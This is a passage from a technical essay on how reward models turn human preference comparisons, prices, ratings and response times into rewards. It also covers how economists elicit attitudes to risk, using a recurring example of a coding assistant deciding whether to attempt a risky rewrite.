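Here u is the true lead and σ is the logistic function. When d is 0, the curve is logistic. At the largest shift, d = 1.5, people hardly notice small differences. A lead of 0.5 wins 51% of comparisons, a lead of 1.5 wins 75% and a lead of 2.5 wins 99%.

A curve like this can make Bradley-Terry rewards badly wrong for gambles. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, and these leads are also the differences in utility that govern people's choices between gambles. People would then trade a certain B for a gamble with a 67% chance of A and a 33% chance of C. At the largest shift, they choose A over B 56% of the time and B over C 94% of the time. Bradley-Terry converts these rates into leads of 0.24 and 2.76, so a policy that maximises average reward would make the trade only if the chance of A were at least 92%.

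All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As the shift grew, DPO and ranking SPO earned less reward, although ranking SPO handled small shifts. Profiled SPO did less well overall, but its performance hardly changed with the shift. Orthogonalized SPO did best throughout.

Kallus also tested the methods on a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, after lightly fine-tuning it on UltraFeedback, a collection of requests and graded answers. The model wrote two answers to each of 5,000 requests. An existing reward model scored them, and Kallus simulated choices from the scores with the same kind of shifted curve. DPO again did worse as the shift grew, and the SPO methods were less affected. This time, ranking SPO was the most stable of the three SPO methods. The other two were noisy, even though Kallus had mixed a 5% share of the logistic curve into each to make training easier.

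Kallus advises reading the language-model results qualitatively. Each setting had four runs, each run saw only about 400 comparisons (100 batches of four), and the evaluation used 64 of the training requests. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a wrong curve can harm a language model's training, but weak evidence about which remedy works best.

### Keeping only the order

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the correct order, which the paper calls order consistency, and so doesn't need the right curve or an estimate of it. The paper assumes only that labelers choose the better answer at least half the time, and more often as the gap in quality widens. A model that agrees with such labels often enough will also get the true order right on most pairs.

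The paper's alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier. Each comparison becomes two training examples, with the winner marked 1 and the loser marked 0, and the classifier learns to predict the mark from the request and one answer. The predicted log-odds serve as the reward. In effect, the classifier estimates how likely an answer is to beat a typical competing answer in the data. Developers can use almost any classifier, including decision trees.

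The researchers compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models (two Gemma models and a Llama model, each with and without extra fine-tuning) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with simulated error rates from 5% to 38%. Each trained reward model then chose the answer it scored highest out of 500, and the labelling model graded that choice. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

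Picking the best of 500 finished answers depends only on their order, so this test doesn't measure how the model handles gambles. In the coding example, suppose people's choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with rewards of 0, 3 and 4 for the broken program, the patch and the rewrite. If the data cover all three pairs equally, an ideal classifier's log-odds imply that the rewrite needs a 74% chance of success, almost the same as Bradley-Terry's 75%. If 80% of the comparisons are between the patch and the rewrite, and the other two pairs get 10% each, the required chance falls to 61%. The classifier ranks the programs correctly in both cases, but collecting more comparisons between working programs would make the assistant more willing to risk a broken one.

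The researchers also had the labelling model compare answers to different requests. This improved the reward models, especially when the two answers to each request were similar in quality and therefore hard to tell apart. In the paper's mathematical model of labelling, doubling the spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. Comparisons across requests could also show which requests matter more, information that Whitfill and Slocum found missing from ordinary preference data. However, although a reward model can score any answer to any request, a person may have no settled opinion on whether a good poem is better than a mediocre answer about tax.

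### Following the majority

Getting the order right is harder when people disagree. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, want to rank answers by average utility across a population, which pooled Bradley-Terry rewards can fail to do. They analyse a case in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the differences between answers follow a bell curve. The pooled fit then recovers a weighted average of people's utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is that person's probability of choosing one of the two answers. On a single pair, this is 0.20 for someone who chooses 73% to 27% and 0.01 for someone who chooses 99% to 1%, so people with strong preferences count for less than they should. (The paper claims that the influence of extremely decided people shrinks to zero. In its own formula, however,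 the falling weight multiplies a growing utility, and the product levels off.)

The sign estimator selects the reward that ranks the fewest pairs against their labels. Unlike Bradley-Terry's loss, its loss doesn't depend on how far apart the rewards are. It recovers the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that liking an answer more than average is as common as liking it less by the same amount. The majority on each pair then favours the answer with the higher average utility. Economists' standard model of varying tastes, which uses a bell curve, meets this condition.

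The researchers tested the method on 200 "digital twins", language-model imitations of real people who had answered about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility to each twin, simulated choices from these utilities and tried to recover their average. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true feature weights was 63 degrees with standard RLHF and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average from 12% to 8%. Sorting users into two groups with separate reward models improved on RLHF too, but by less, and three or five groups gave worse results than two.

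The method achieved these substantial gains without requiring the twins' preferences to be symmetric, but the remaining angle of 41 degrees is large. If answers varied equally in every direction of the feature space, that angle would mean disagreement on 23% of pairs. Much of the error must therefore concern features that rarely differed between the tested answers. Those features could matter if a policy learned to write unusual answers.

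When preferences are strongly asymmetric, the sign estimator can still rank the option with lower average utility first. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit, 30% prefer B by 10, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A wins 51% of the comparisons, although B's average utility is 2.3 units higher. Aouad and colleagues use a case of this kind to criticise standard RLHF, but the sign estimator would also rank A first. With only one pair, the two methods always agree on the winner. They can differ when one reward function has to fit many pairs, because fitting Bradley-Terry to the choice rates on some pairs may reverse the majority's ranking on others.

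For a general reward function, the sign estimator recovers only the order of outcomes, so it does not determine the threshold for any gamble. If utility is a weighted sum of known features and the answers vary enough, it also recovers the relative sizes of the differences in utility. Those sizes depend on the assumption that utility is linear in each feature, so the method replaces an assumption about the link function with one about how features affect utility.

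### The cost in data and stability

The theoretical guarantees give a rough idea of how much more data these methods need. For large datasets, the table shows how many times as many comparisons are needed to halve the guaranteed error, ignoring slowly changing factors. The guarantees measure different kinds of error and describe bad cases, so they don't predict how any particular model will perform.

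| Method and setting | Data needed to halve the guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| Orthogonalized or ranking SPO, simple class of policies | 4 times |
| Sign estimator, utility linear in features | 8 times |
| Orthogonalized SPO, a much richer class | 16 times |
| Ranking SPO, the same richer class | 4,096 times |

In statistics, halving the error usually takes four times as much data, so for a simple class of policies, leaving the shape of the curve unspecified does little to slow the rate at which errors shrink. The amount of data needed rises steeply for richer classes, and language models are a very rich class. Profiled SPO has no entry because Kallus proves only that its error eventually goes to zero.

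The methods also differ in the noise they can tolerate. SPO requires the same link function for every request. Methods that use only the majority on each pair, such as the sign estimator, can allow for people being more consistent about some requests than others. However, they ignore the size of each majority, which SPO uses to estimate the sizes of leads.

Optimisation is also harder. The sign estimator's count of mistakes has no useful slope, so Aouad and colleagues replace each step in the count with a smooth curve that they sharpen during training. The usual logistic loss would be easier to minimise, but it would produce the standard RLHF estimate again. If the network cannot represent the best policy, SPO's three learners may converge to three different policies, because each measures closeness to the data differently.

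### Doing without a single reward

All the methods so far give each answer its own reward, so they cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A general preference model takes two answers together and predicts how often people would choose the first. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results for two 27-billion-parameter reward models from the AI developer DeepSeek. One reads answers in pairs and averaged 69.0% on four benchmarks. The other, a Bradley-Terry model that scores each answer separately, averaged 68.6%, so reading answers in pairs improved accuracy only slightly in this comparison. Scoring pairs also takes much more computation, since 500 answers need 500 separate rewards but form 124,750 pairs.

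A cheaper design gives each answer a short list of numbers. With two numbers per answer, the lead of answer i over answer j can be

aᵢbⱼ − aⱼbᵢ

which the logistic curve then turns into a choice rate. If b is 1 for every answer, this is just the difference between two rewards, as in Bradley-Terry. If the three pairs of numbers are points spaced evenly around a circle, each answer beats the next and the last beats the first.

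Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses such predictions to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In a cycle where each majority is two thirds, that policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. A learner that always switched to whatever beats its latest policy would go from A to C to B and back to A forever. Algorithms can prevent this by averaging over earlier policies or adding a KL penalty.

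Without a reward there is no utility scale to inspect, but comparing policies by their average chance of winning still ranks gambles in a definite way. If policy 1 produces outcome i with probability pᵢ and policy 2 produces outcome j with probability qⱼ, policy 1 wins with probability

sum over i and j of pᵢ qⱼ P(i over j)

If the only options are attempting the coding rewrite and making the patch, Nash learning without a KL penalty switches to the rewrite once it has a 66% chance of success. IPO had the same threshold when all the comparison answers were patches. Making failure worse hardly changes the threshold, because a failure that wastes an hour and a failure that destroys every backup both count as one lost comparison.

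Averaging win probabilities can create cycles among gambles even when everyone agrees about the outcomes. Suppose there are five finished programs, numbered from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and people always choose the better one. The first assistant always produces program 3. The second produces program 5 with probability 0.4 and program 2 otherwise. The third produces program 4 with probability 0.6 and program 1 otherwise. The first assistant beats the second 60% of the time, the second beats the third 64% of the time, and the third beats the first 60% of the time. Ranking the assistants by average utility could not produce this cycle, whatever utilities the programs were assigned. A Nash policy restricted to these three assistants would choose among them at random, picking the first with probability 0.41 and each of the others with probability 0.29.

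One argument for Nash learning is that win probabilities can be observed, whereas average utility depends on how much better one answer is than another, which comparisons may not reveal. This is a good reason to use win probabilities for choosing between styles of answer. The argument is weak when outcomes differ greatly in how much harm they do, because a failure can become more serious without changing the ranking.

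### Richer models of how people choose

Some researchers keep a single utility and improve the account of how it leads to choices. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (NeurIPS 2024), De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues deal with context effects, in which people's choice between two options depends on what else is on offer. In their example, 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a London trip without coffee raises the share who choose London with coffee to 40%. Bradley-Terry cannot explain this increase, because under that model a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones.

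Their model assumes that people have stable utilities but estimate them with error. People also compare the options feature by feature, again with some mistakes, and use these comparisons to improve their estimates. The inferior London trip makes the other one more attractive because people can easily tell which of the two is better. Calculating the model exactly is impractical, so the researchers train neural networks to approximate it.

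De Peuter and colleagues tested the model on four sets of human choices. Compared with Bradley-Terry, a version that also lets features influence one another's weight reduced a standard measure of misfit by 6% for hotels, 5% for voting districts, 4% for rental properties and 1% for cars. An existing, simpler model of context effects did best on the cars. These results are good evidence that context affects choices, which could matter for training data in which labelers rank several answers at once. The study is less informative about attitudes to risk. When the researchers checked their networks on choices between gambles, they took each gamble's utility to be its probability of winning multiplied by its payoff, so their simulated people were risk-neutral in money by assumption.

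Other models replace the single reward with a distribution. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Two peaks in the distribution can represent two groups of people who disagree about an answer.

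A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% on the four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model, but the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on one of them, 68.3% to 63.9%. The two also started from different base models, so the formula may not explain the difference in their averages.

A distribution over ratings describes uncertainty about how good a finished answer is, not about what will happen after an action, so it doesn't give a system what it would need to handle risk. The distances between ratings are also arbitrary, because the training formula depends only on which rating is higher. Changing the ratings 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 10 leaves every predicted choice the same. But if a developer uses the average rating as the reward, a policy that needed a 50% chance of the top rating, with a 1 otherwise, to give up a sure 2 will now need only about an 11%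 chance. The researchers can also train the model with labels that mark answers as good, normal or bad. These labels tie parts of the scale to levels of quality, but they don't determine how much better good is than normal.

None of these methods shows that the scale it recovers is the one people would use for gambles. Kallus's tests used the same reward to generate the choices and to score the policies, so recovering it counted as success by design. With real people, even perfect estimates of the link function and the rewards would lead to the same policy for a cautious person and a bold person who made identical comparisons.

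## Asking how strong a preference is

A labeler who prefers a patch to a broken program can also say how much better the patch is. A developer who records that answer doesn't have to infer the strength of the preference from how often people disagree. Researchers have asked labelers for a price or a rating, and have also timed their choices. All these methods concern finished answers, so using the results to rank gambles requires a further assumption about risk.

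### Naming a price

Whitfill and Slocum proved that error-free comparisons can't always identify the best model. They propose having labelers rank two answers to a request, then enter the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay.

The prices take the place of the link function. If w is what a labeler would pay to move from answer y to answer y′ on request x, the reward model minimises the sum of

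( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

Each difference in reward is then as close as possible to the price people would pay. In the coding example, people might pay $30 to have the patch instead of the broken program, and another $10 to have the rewrite instead of the patch. The rewards are then 0, 30 and 40, and the assistant attempts the rewrite if its chance of success is above 75%, the same threshold as before. If people would pay $90 for the patch and still another $10 for the rewrite, the threshold rises to 90%, even if they choose between the finished programs at the same rates.

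A version without a separate reward model, cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO), replaces r with the reward that the policy implies. It minimises the sum of

( β log( π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − w )²

A dollar is the same unit on every request, so prices can also show that correcting dangerous medical advice matters more than improving the style of another answer. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with accurate prices for every pair of answers, maximising the average fitted reward always finds the model the developer likes best.

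They used the question to build a public dataset, CardinalPrefs. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The labelers reported that naming a price took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing. The prices vary sensibly. On the dataset's scale, one labeler valued replacing a stray spreadsheet error with a full answer about data structures at 6.34. Elsewhere, a slightly better definition of the nuclear family was worth 0.13.

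Whitfill and Slocum found a distribution of prices with a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic distribution they argue Bradley-Terry implies. This is little evidence against the logistic curve, because Bradley-Terry predicts a logistic distribution only for repeated judgments of a single pair. Prices for thousands of pairs with different gaps in reward can form many shapes, depending on which pairs the dataset contains.

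They also trained one model with CDPO and another with DPO, then compared each model's implicit reward differences with unseen prices. CDPO's mean squared error was 56% lower. Some of this gap may come from the size of the predictions rather than from information about preference strength. If prices average zero with a standard deviation of 1, a model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 1. A model whose predictions have the same average and spread as the prices, but are unrelated to them, has an error of 2. The first model's error is 50% lower, although neither model's predictions contain any information about the prices. When prices are hard to predict, CDPO learns to keep its predictions small in the units used by the test, and DPO doesn't.

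### Training on prices

The most direct test used two models that differed on only three requests, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. Training could only choose how to mix the two models, and it succeeded if it gave more weight to the one the labeler preferred. Over 401 cases, CDPO succeeded 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. (The numbers overlap because either choice counted as right when a labeler liked both models equally.)

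Prices helped here, although choices alone led to the right model in five cases out of six. The labelers who named the prices also judged the models, and some may have made that judgment by adding up their three prices. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several designs and expanded this one because its early results looked promising, which could exaggerate the advantage.

Their second experiment trained the language model Mistral-7B on preferences simulated by a reward model, which scored both answers in each pair. CDPO received the exact difference between the scores, while DPO received only which score was higher. CDPO's average reward was about 50% higher than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with large differences. This gives an idea of how much perfect information about preference strength could help.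 Real labelers can't provide such exact information, and DPO's labels contained no mistakes from which it could have estimated strength.

The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the real prices. The first five rows of the table give the share of held-out pairs that each model's implicit reward ranked the same way as the labeler did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. The Arena-Hard benchmark compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

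| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| All pairs, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which is the trade-off that prices should produce. But both CDPO and DPO ranked pairs only slightly better than chance, and both lost more than 94% of their Arena-Hard comparisons. The style results equal 6/9 and 5/9, so they may rest on very few examples. The results also depend heavily on β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. With β at 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly, which is worse than chance. CDPO stayed ahead on the price-weighted measure at all three settings, so the direction of the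 effect is more believable than its size. The two methods scored almost the same on tests of factual knowledge.

### What a price assumes

Nobody paid anything in these experiments, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments were broadly similar. Doubling every price would do no harm, because it would change only the unit of reward. Uneven exaggeration would distort the rewards, for example if people named a large sum for a safer answer because that seems the responsible thing to do.

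Five labelers are also very few, and each training pair was priced by only one of them. On a small set of shared pairs, they agreed about 67% of the time, somewhat less than InstructGPT's labelers did on plain choices. Some of the data aren't in dollars, because the researchers also tried setting one reference improvement to 1 and asking for other values relative to it. To combine the labelers' answers, they divide each person's prices by that person's standard deviation. This stops a wealthy or extravagant labeler from dominating the data, but it assumes that typical improvements matter equally to everyone.

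The proof that prices lead to the best model also assumes that the developer's preferences over models obey expected utility theory and that value is linear in money. Linearity means that an improvement is worth the same number of dollars however much a person has already spent or won. Together, these assumptions imply that people are risk-neutral in dollars, so they don't describe someone who would take a sure $26 over a coin flip for $100. Assuming risk neutrality is reasonable for small sums, over which most utility curves are nearly straight. It is much less plausible when a failed rewrite could destroy a company's backups, because the price people name may then depend mainly on what they can afford.

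Asking for prices replaces Bradley-Terry's assumption about choice rates but still requires an assumption about attitudes to risk. That assumption matters less for trade-offs between requests, the problem Whitfill and Slocum set out to solve, because the total value of a model's improvements over thousands of requests is fairly predictable.

### Timing the choice

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, and a computer can record their speed without asking them anything. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard psychological account of this pattern, the drift-diffusion model. A person accumulates noisy evidence about two options, and the evidence drifts towards the better one at a speed equal to the difference in reward, d. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a limit on either side. With the limits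 at +1 and −1, and ignoring the time needed to take in the options,

chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2d))

average decision time = tanh(d) / d

The first formula is Bradley-Terry with a different unit. Together, the two formulas imply that d equals the difference between the winner's and loser's shares of choices, divided by the average time.

Response times add the most information when people nearly all agree, because their choices then reveal little about how strong the preference is. If one option wins 99% of comparisons and another wins 99.99%, a developer would need several hundred comparisons to tell the two cases apart by counting votes. Under the drift-diffusion model, the average decision in the second case takes half as long, a difference the developer could usually detect from a few dozen timed choices. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni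 and colleagues prove that the error in rewards estimated from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error grows much more slowly when response times are included. Their method also did consistently better than choices alone in experiments that included preferences between images.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same account of timing to a model that adapts to a new kind of person from examples of that person's judgments, without further training. Choices alone are not always enough for the model to adapt to people whose rewards differ from those seen in training, but adding response times removes this limitation.

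Both methods keep the logistic curve because it is part of the drift-diffusion model. Response times can improve the estimate of a Bradley-Terry lead, but they aren't evidence that Bradley-Terry is true.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons. A group might contain one labeler's judgments of texts of similar length, so that the method never compares a slow reader's response times with a fast reader's.

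Within each group, ResponseRank sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary item at the bottom. This item, the anchor, has a score fixed at zero. Each real comparison has a score s, the winner's reward minus the loser's. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed rankings as probable as possible under the Plackett-Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top and picks each next item with probability proportional to exp(s). If comparison 1 was faster than comparison 2, the probability of their ranking is

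exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The anchor makes training depend on which answer won, since a comparison whose winner has the lower reward gets a negative score and would probably rank below zero. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1), the Bradley-Terry probability. Developers can therefore mix timed and untimed comparisons in one dataset.

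In the coding example, people might choose the patch over the broken program faster than they choose the rewrite over the patch. The patch's lead over the broken program would then be larger than the rewrite's lead over the patch, so the rewrite would need a success rate above one half. That single ranking can't show whether the required rate is 55% or 95%. Many overlapping rankings of sufficiently varied options could, because consistent judgments of which difference is larger yield a cardinal scale. With sparser data, the exponentials in the Plackett-Luce formula determine what the rankings don't, much as the logistic curve does in Bradley-Terry.

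### Scoring the learned distances

Accuracy tests measure only whether a reward model picks the better answer. To measure whether it has also learned how much better that answer is, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation. They draw random pairs of answers and calculate the correlation between the absolute values of the true and predicted gaps in utility. A value of 1 means the predicted gaps are right apart from their unit, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about the sizes of the true gaps. Changing the zero or unit of the rewards doesn't affect the correlation, so this measure would avoid the problem with squared errors in the CardinalPrefs test.

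If the true utilities of the three programs are 0, 3 and 4, a model that scored them by their Bradley-Terry strengths of 1, 20 and 55 would rank them perfectly, but the correlation between its score differences and the true utility differences over the three pairs would be below 0.4. Even when the correlation is high, rewards can be badly wrong about gambles. The rewards that the logistic and Cauchy curves gave these programs have a correlation of 0.98, although one set implies a threshold of 75% and the other 88%.

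The measure also requires the true utilities. For real data, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest fitting Bradley-Terry to the whole dataset and treating the result as the truth when testing models trained on parts of it. This is practical for comparing methods that assume Bradley-Terry, but it would penalise a model for getting distances right where Bradley-Terry gets them wrong.

In simulations with known utilities and 50 training comparisons, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's full-data results with 61% to 83% of the data. When choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the distance correlation rose from 0.53 with Bradley-Terry to 0.68 with ResponseRank. When a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times, which made the times noisier, the correlation rose only from 0.50 to 0.56. Grouping the comparisons was essential because the simulated labelers worked at very different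 speeds. Ranking all the comparisons together reduced ResponseRank's correlations to 0.38 and 0.33, below those of Bradley-Terry, which used no response times.

### Why speed is an imperfect sign

On real text, response times made the reward models worse. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair and ranked the comparisons by different signs of how strong the preference was. They scored the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

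| Sign of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Labeler's own statement (slight or clear) | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four people | 55.6 |

Speed was no more useful than a random order. One likely reason is that MultiPref's recorded times included the time labelers spent answering extra questions and justifying their choices. Longer texts took longer to judge, with a typical correlation of 0.47 for a single labeler, while the correlation between time and disagreement was only 0.05. A simpler task might give less noisy times, but labelers also slow down when they are tired or unusually careful, and people sometimes linger over two options because they care a lot about both.

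Even perfectly recorded response times would measure how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. A reader notices a misspelling at once but may need several minutes to realise that a recommended dose is dangerous. Ranking those two choices by speed would make the spelling correction look more important than the medical one.

Agreement worked best, and it needed no grouping. With it, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. That saving doesn't account for the work of measuring agreement, which took four judgments per pair. Putting the same agreement scores into Bradley-Terry as target probabilities raised its score by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant, so the ranking method probably accounts for some of the improvement. But agreement is closely related to a choice rate, so it also can't show that dangerous medical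 advice matters more than a spelling error.

### Rating each answer

A more familiar method is to have people rate each answer separately, for example from 0 to 4. Developers can then fit rewards to the ratings by minimizing squared error. Whitfill and Slocum say that earlier researchers avoided such feedback because they expected it to be noisy, inconsistent between people and tiring to give. One person may give a 3 to an answer that another would give a 4. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers, so their general strictness or generosity cancels out.

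To compare the two approaches fairly, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers. Annotators rated each answer on several five-point scales, then chose between two answers and said whether their choice was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

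| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

Both modified Bradley-Terry methods code the three degrees of preference as 1, 2 and 3. The margin version subtracts this number from the winner's lead before applying the logistic curve, which pushes the model towards larger leads for stronger preferences. The scaled version multiplies the loss by the number, as if a "much better" comparison appeared three times in the data. Scaling closed most of the gap with training on ratings, and combining ratings with preferences gave the best results. A further adjustment brought the combined model to 94.1%, the highest score on the benchmark's leaderboard at the start of October 2024. These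 differences are small and concern only how the models rank answers.

The same data give some support to the worry about inconsistency. Annotators' raw agreement about the direction and strength of preferences was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed pairs on which even those differed widely or whose average was close to a tie. Much of the final consistency therefore comes from discarding disagreement, some of which may have reflected real differences in what people wanted.

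Ratings also miss fine distinctions. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Across the whole dataset, though, the gap in ratings and the stated strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90, so the two questions gave largely the same information.

Neither question establishes how much a step on the scale is worth. Whitfill and Slocum object that an answer rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully one fifth as good as an answer rated 5. If people rate the broken program 0, the patch 3 and the rewrite 4, averaging the ratings again means that the rewrite needs a 75% chance of working to match the patch. A failure that also destroys every backup can't score below 0 either, so if the other two ratings stay the same, the assistant will still accept a 25% risk of it. The amount people would pay to avoid that failure, unlike its rating, could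 rise with the damage.

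## Asking people about gambles directly

Ranking gambles from comparisons, prices or ratings of finished answers requires an extra assumption. Economists and psychologists have long measured attitudes to risk more directly, by offering people gambles and seeing which ones they accept. Their methods don't need a link function, but the results depend on how people treat probabilities and how the researcher asks the question.

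### The standard gamble and the certainty equivalent

In a standard gamble, the researcher fixes three outcomes and varies a probability. In the coding example, the researcher asks how likely the rewrite must be to work before a person would give up a sure patch to attempt it. Suppose the person says 90%. If expected utility theory describes their choices, and the broken program has utility 0 and the working rewrite has utility 1, the patch has utility 0.9.

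In a certainty-equivalent question, the researcher fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome. The person with square-root utility would trade a coin flip for $100 or nothing for a sure $25, so $25 lies halfway between $0 and $100 in utility. The researcher can then ask about a flip between $0 and $25 (worth $6.25 to this person) and one between $25 and $100 (worth $56.25), and continue until there are enough points to draw a curve. This method requires outcomes that the researcher can adjust in small steps, like money. A standard gamble only requires adjustable probabilities, so it also works when the outcomes are three particular programs.

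Both methods assume that people take the stated probabilities at face value, but on average they don't. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) cites evidence that people tend to treat chances below about one third as larger than they are, and chances above one third as smaller.

A second person might value every dollar equally but square the probability of the better result, as in the simple version of Buchak's theory. An even chance then has a weight of one quarter, so this person also values the coin flip at $25. A researcher who assumes expected utility would conclude that extra dollars matter less and less to both people, which is true only of the first. Asking about the flip between $25 and $100 doesn't expose the mistake, because the researcher can fit the second person's answer of $43.75 with a different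 utility curve.

Standard gambles have the same problem. Someone whose utilities for the three programs are 0, 3 and 4, and who squares probabilities, will ask for an 87% chance of success. The researcher then records a utility of 0.87 for the patch, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the right figure is 0.75. An assistant that averages the recorded utilities handles this gamble as the person wants but gets others wrong. In the first of the Allais choices, for example, it gives up the certain patch, which the person would have kept.

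### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe solve this by comparing two gambles that use the same probabilities. Suppose one coin flip pays $100 on heads and $9 on tails, and another pays some larger sum on heads but only $1 on tails. The researcher asks how large that sum must be for the two flips to be equally good. The person with square-root utility says $144. The researcher then replaces the $100 with $144 and repeats the question, and the person says $196.

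Let w be the weight that the person gives to heads, whatever it is. The first answer, x₁, satisfies

w u(x₁) + (1 − w) u(1) = w u(100) + (1 − w) u(9)

which rearranges to

w [u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − w) [u(9) − u(1)]

The second answer, x₂, satisfies the same equation with x₂ in place of x₁ and x₁ in place of 100. The right side hasn't changed, so

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(100)

The weight cancels out, so the two steps are equal in utility. This assumes nothing about the shape of the utility curve and requires only that the weight stay the same from one question to the next. In Buchak's theory and others like it, this means that heads must always pay more than tails.

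The table gives the answers of three people to a series of these questions.

| Person | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility, true probabilities | $144 | $196 | $256 |
| Straight-line utility, squared probabilities | $124 | $148 | $172 |
| Square-root utility, squared probabilities | $256 | $484 | $784 |

The second person's answers rise by $24 each time, which correctly shows that every dollar matters equally to them. The other two people's answers rise by growing amounts, as they should when each extra dollar matters less than the last. Once the researcher knows a person's utility curve, they can find the weight that person gives to a probability by asking a single certainty-equivalent question. The second person has a straight-line curve but values the coin flip for $100 at only $25, so they must give an even chance a weight of one quarter.

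Wakker and Deneffe tried all three methods on the same people. In one experiment, 54 people imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose between two operations before learning which disease it was. How long they would live depended on both the disease and the operation. The trade-off questions started from 6 years of life and produced four longer lifespans, equally spaced in utility. These averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If expected utility theory described these people's choices, the other two methods would have given the same utilities.

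| Utility (6 years = 0, 31.5 years = 1) | Trade-off method | Certainty equivalent | Chance required in the standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 years | 10.1 years | 53.5% |
| 0.50 | 17.0 years | 15.2 years | 69.8% |
| 0.75 | 23.1 years | 21.4 years | 87.5% |

The standard gamble differed most from the trade-off method. People wanted better than even odds before they would give up an outcome that the trade-off questions placed only a quarter of the way up the scale. Probability weighting is one possible explanation. Wakker and Deneffe also suggest that people who have to name a probability pay extra attention to probabilities, and so dislike the risk more.

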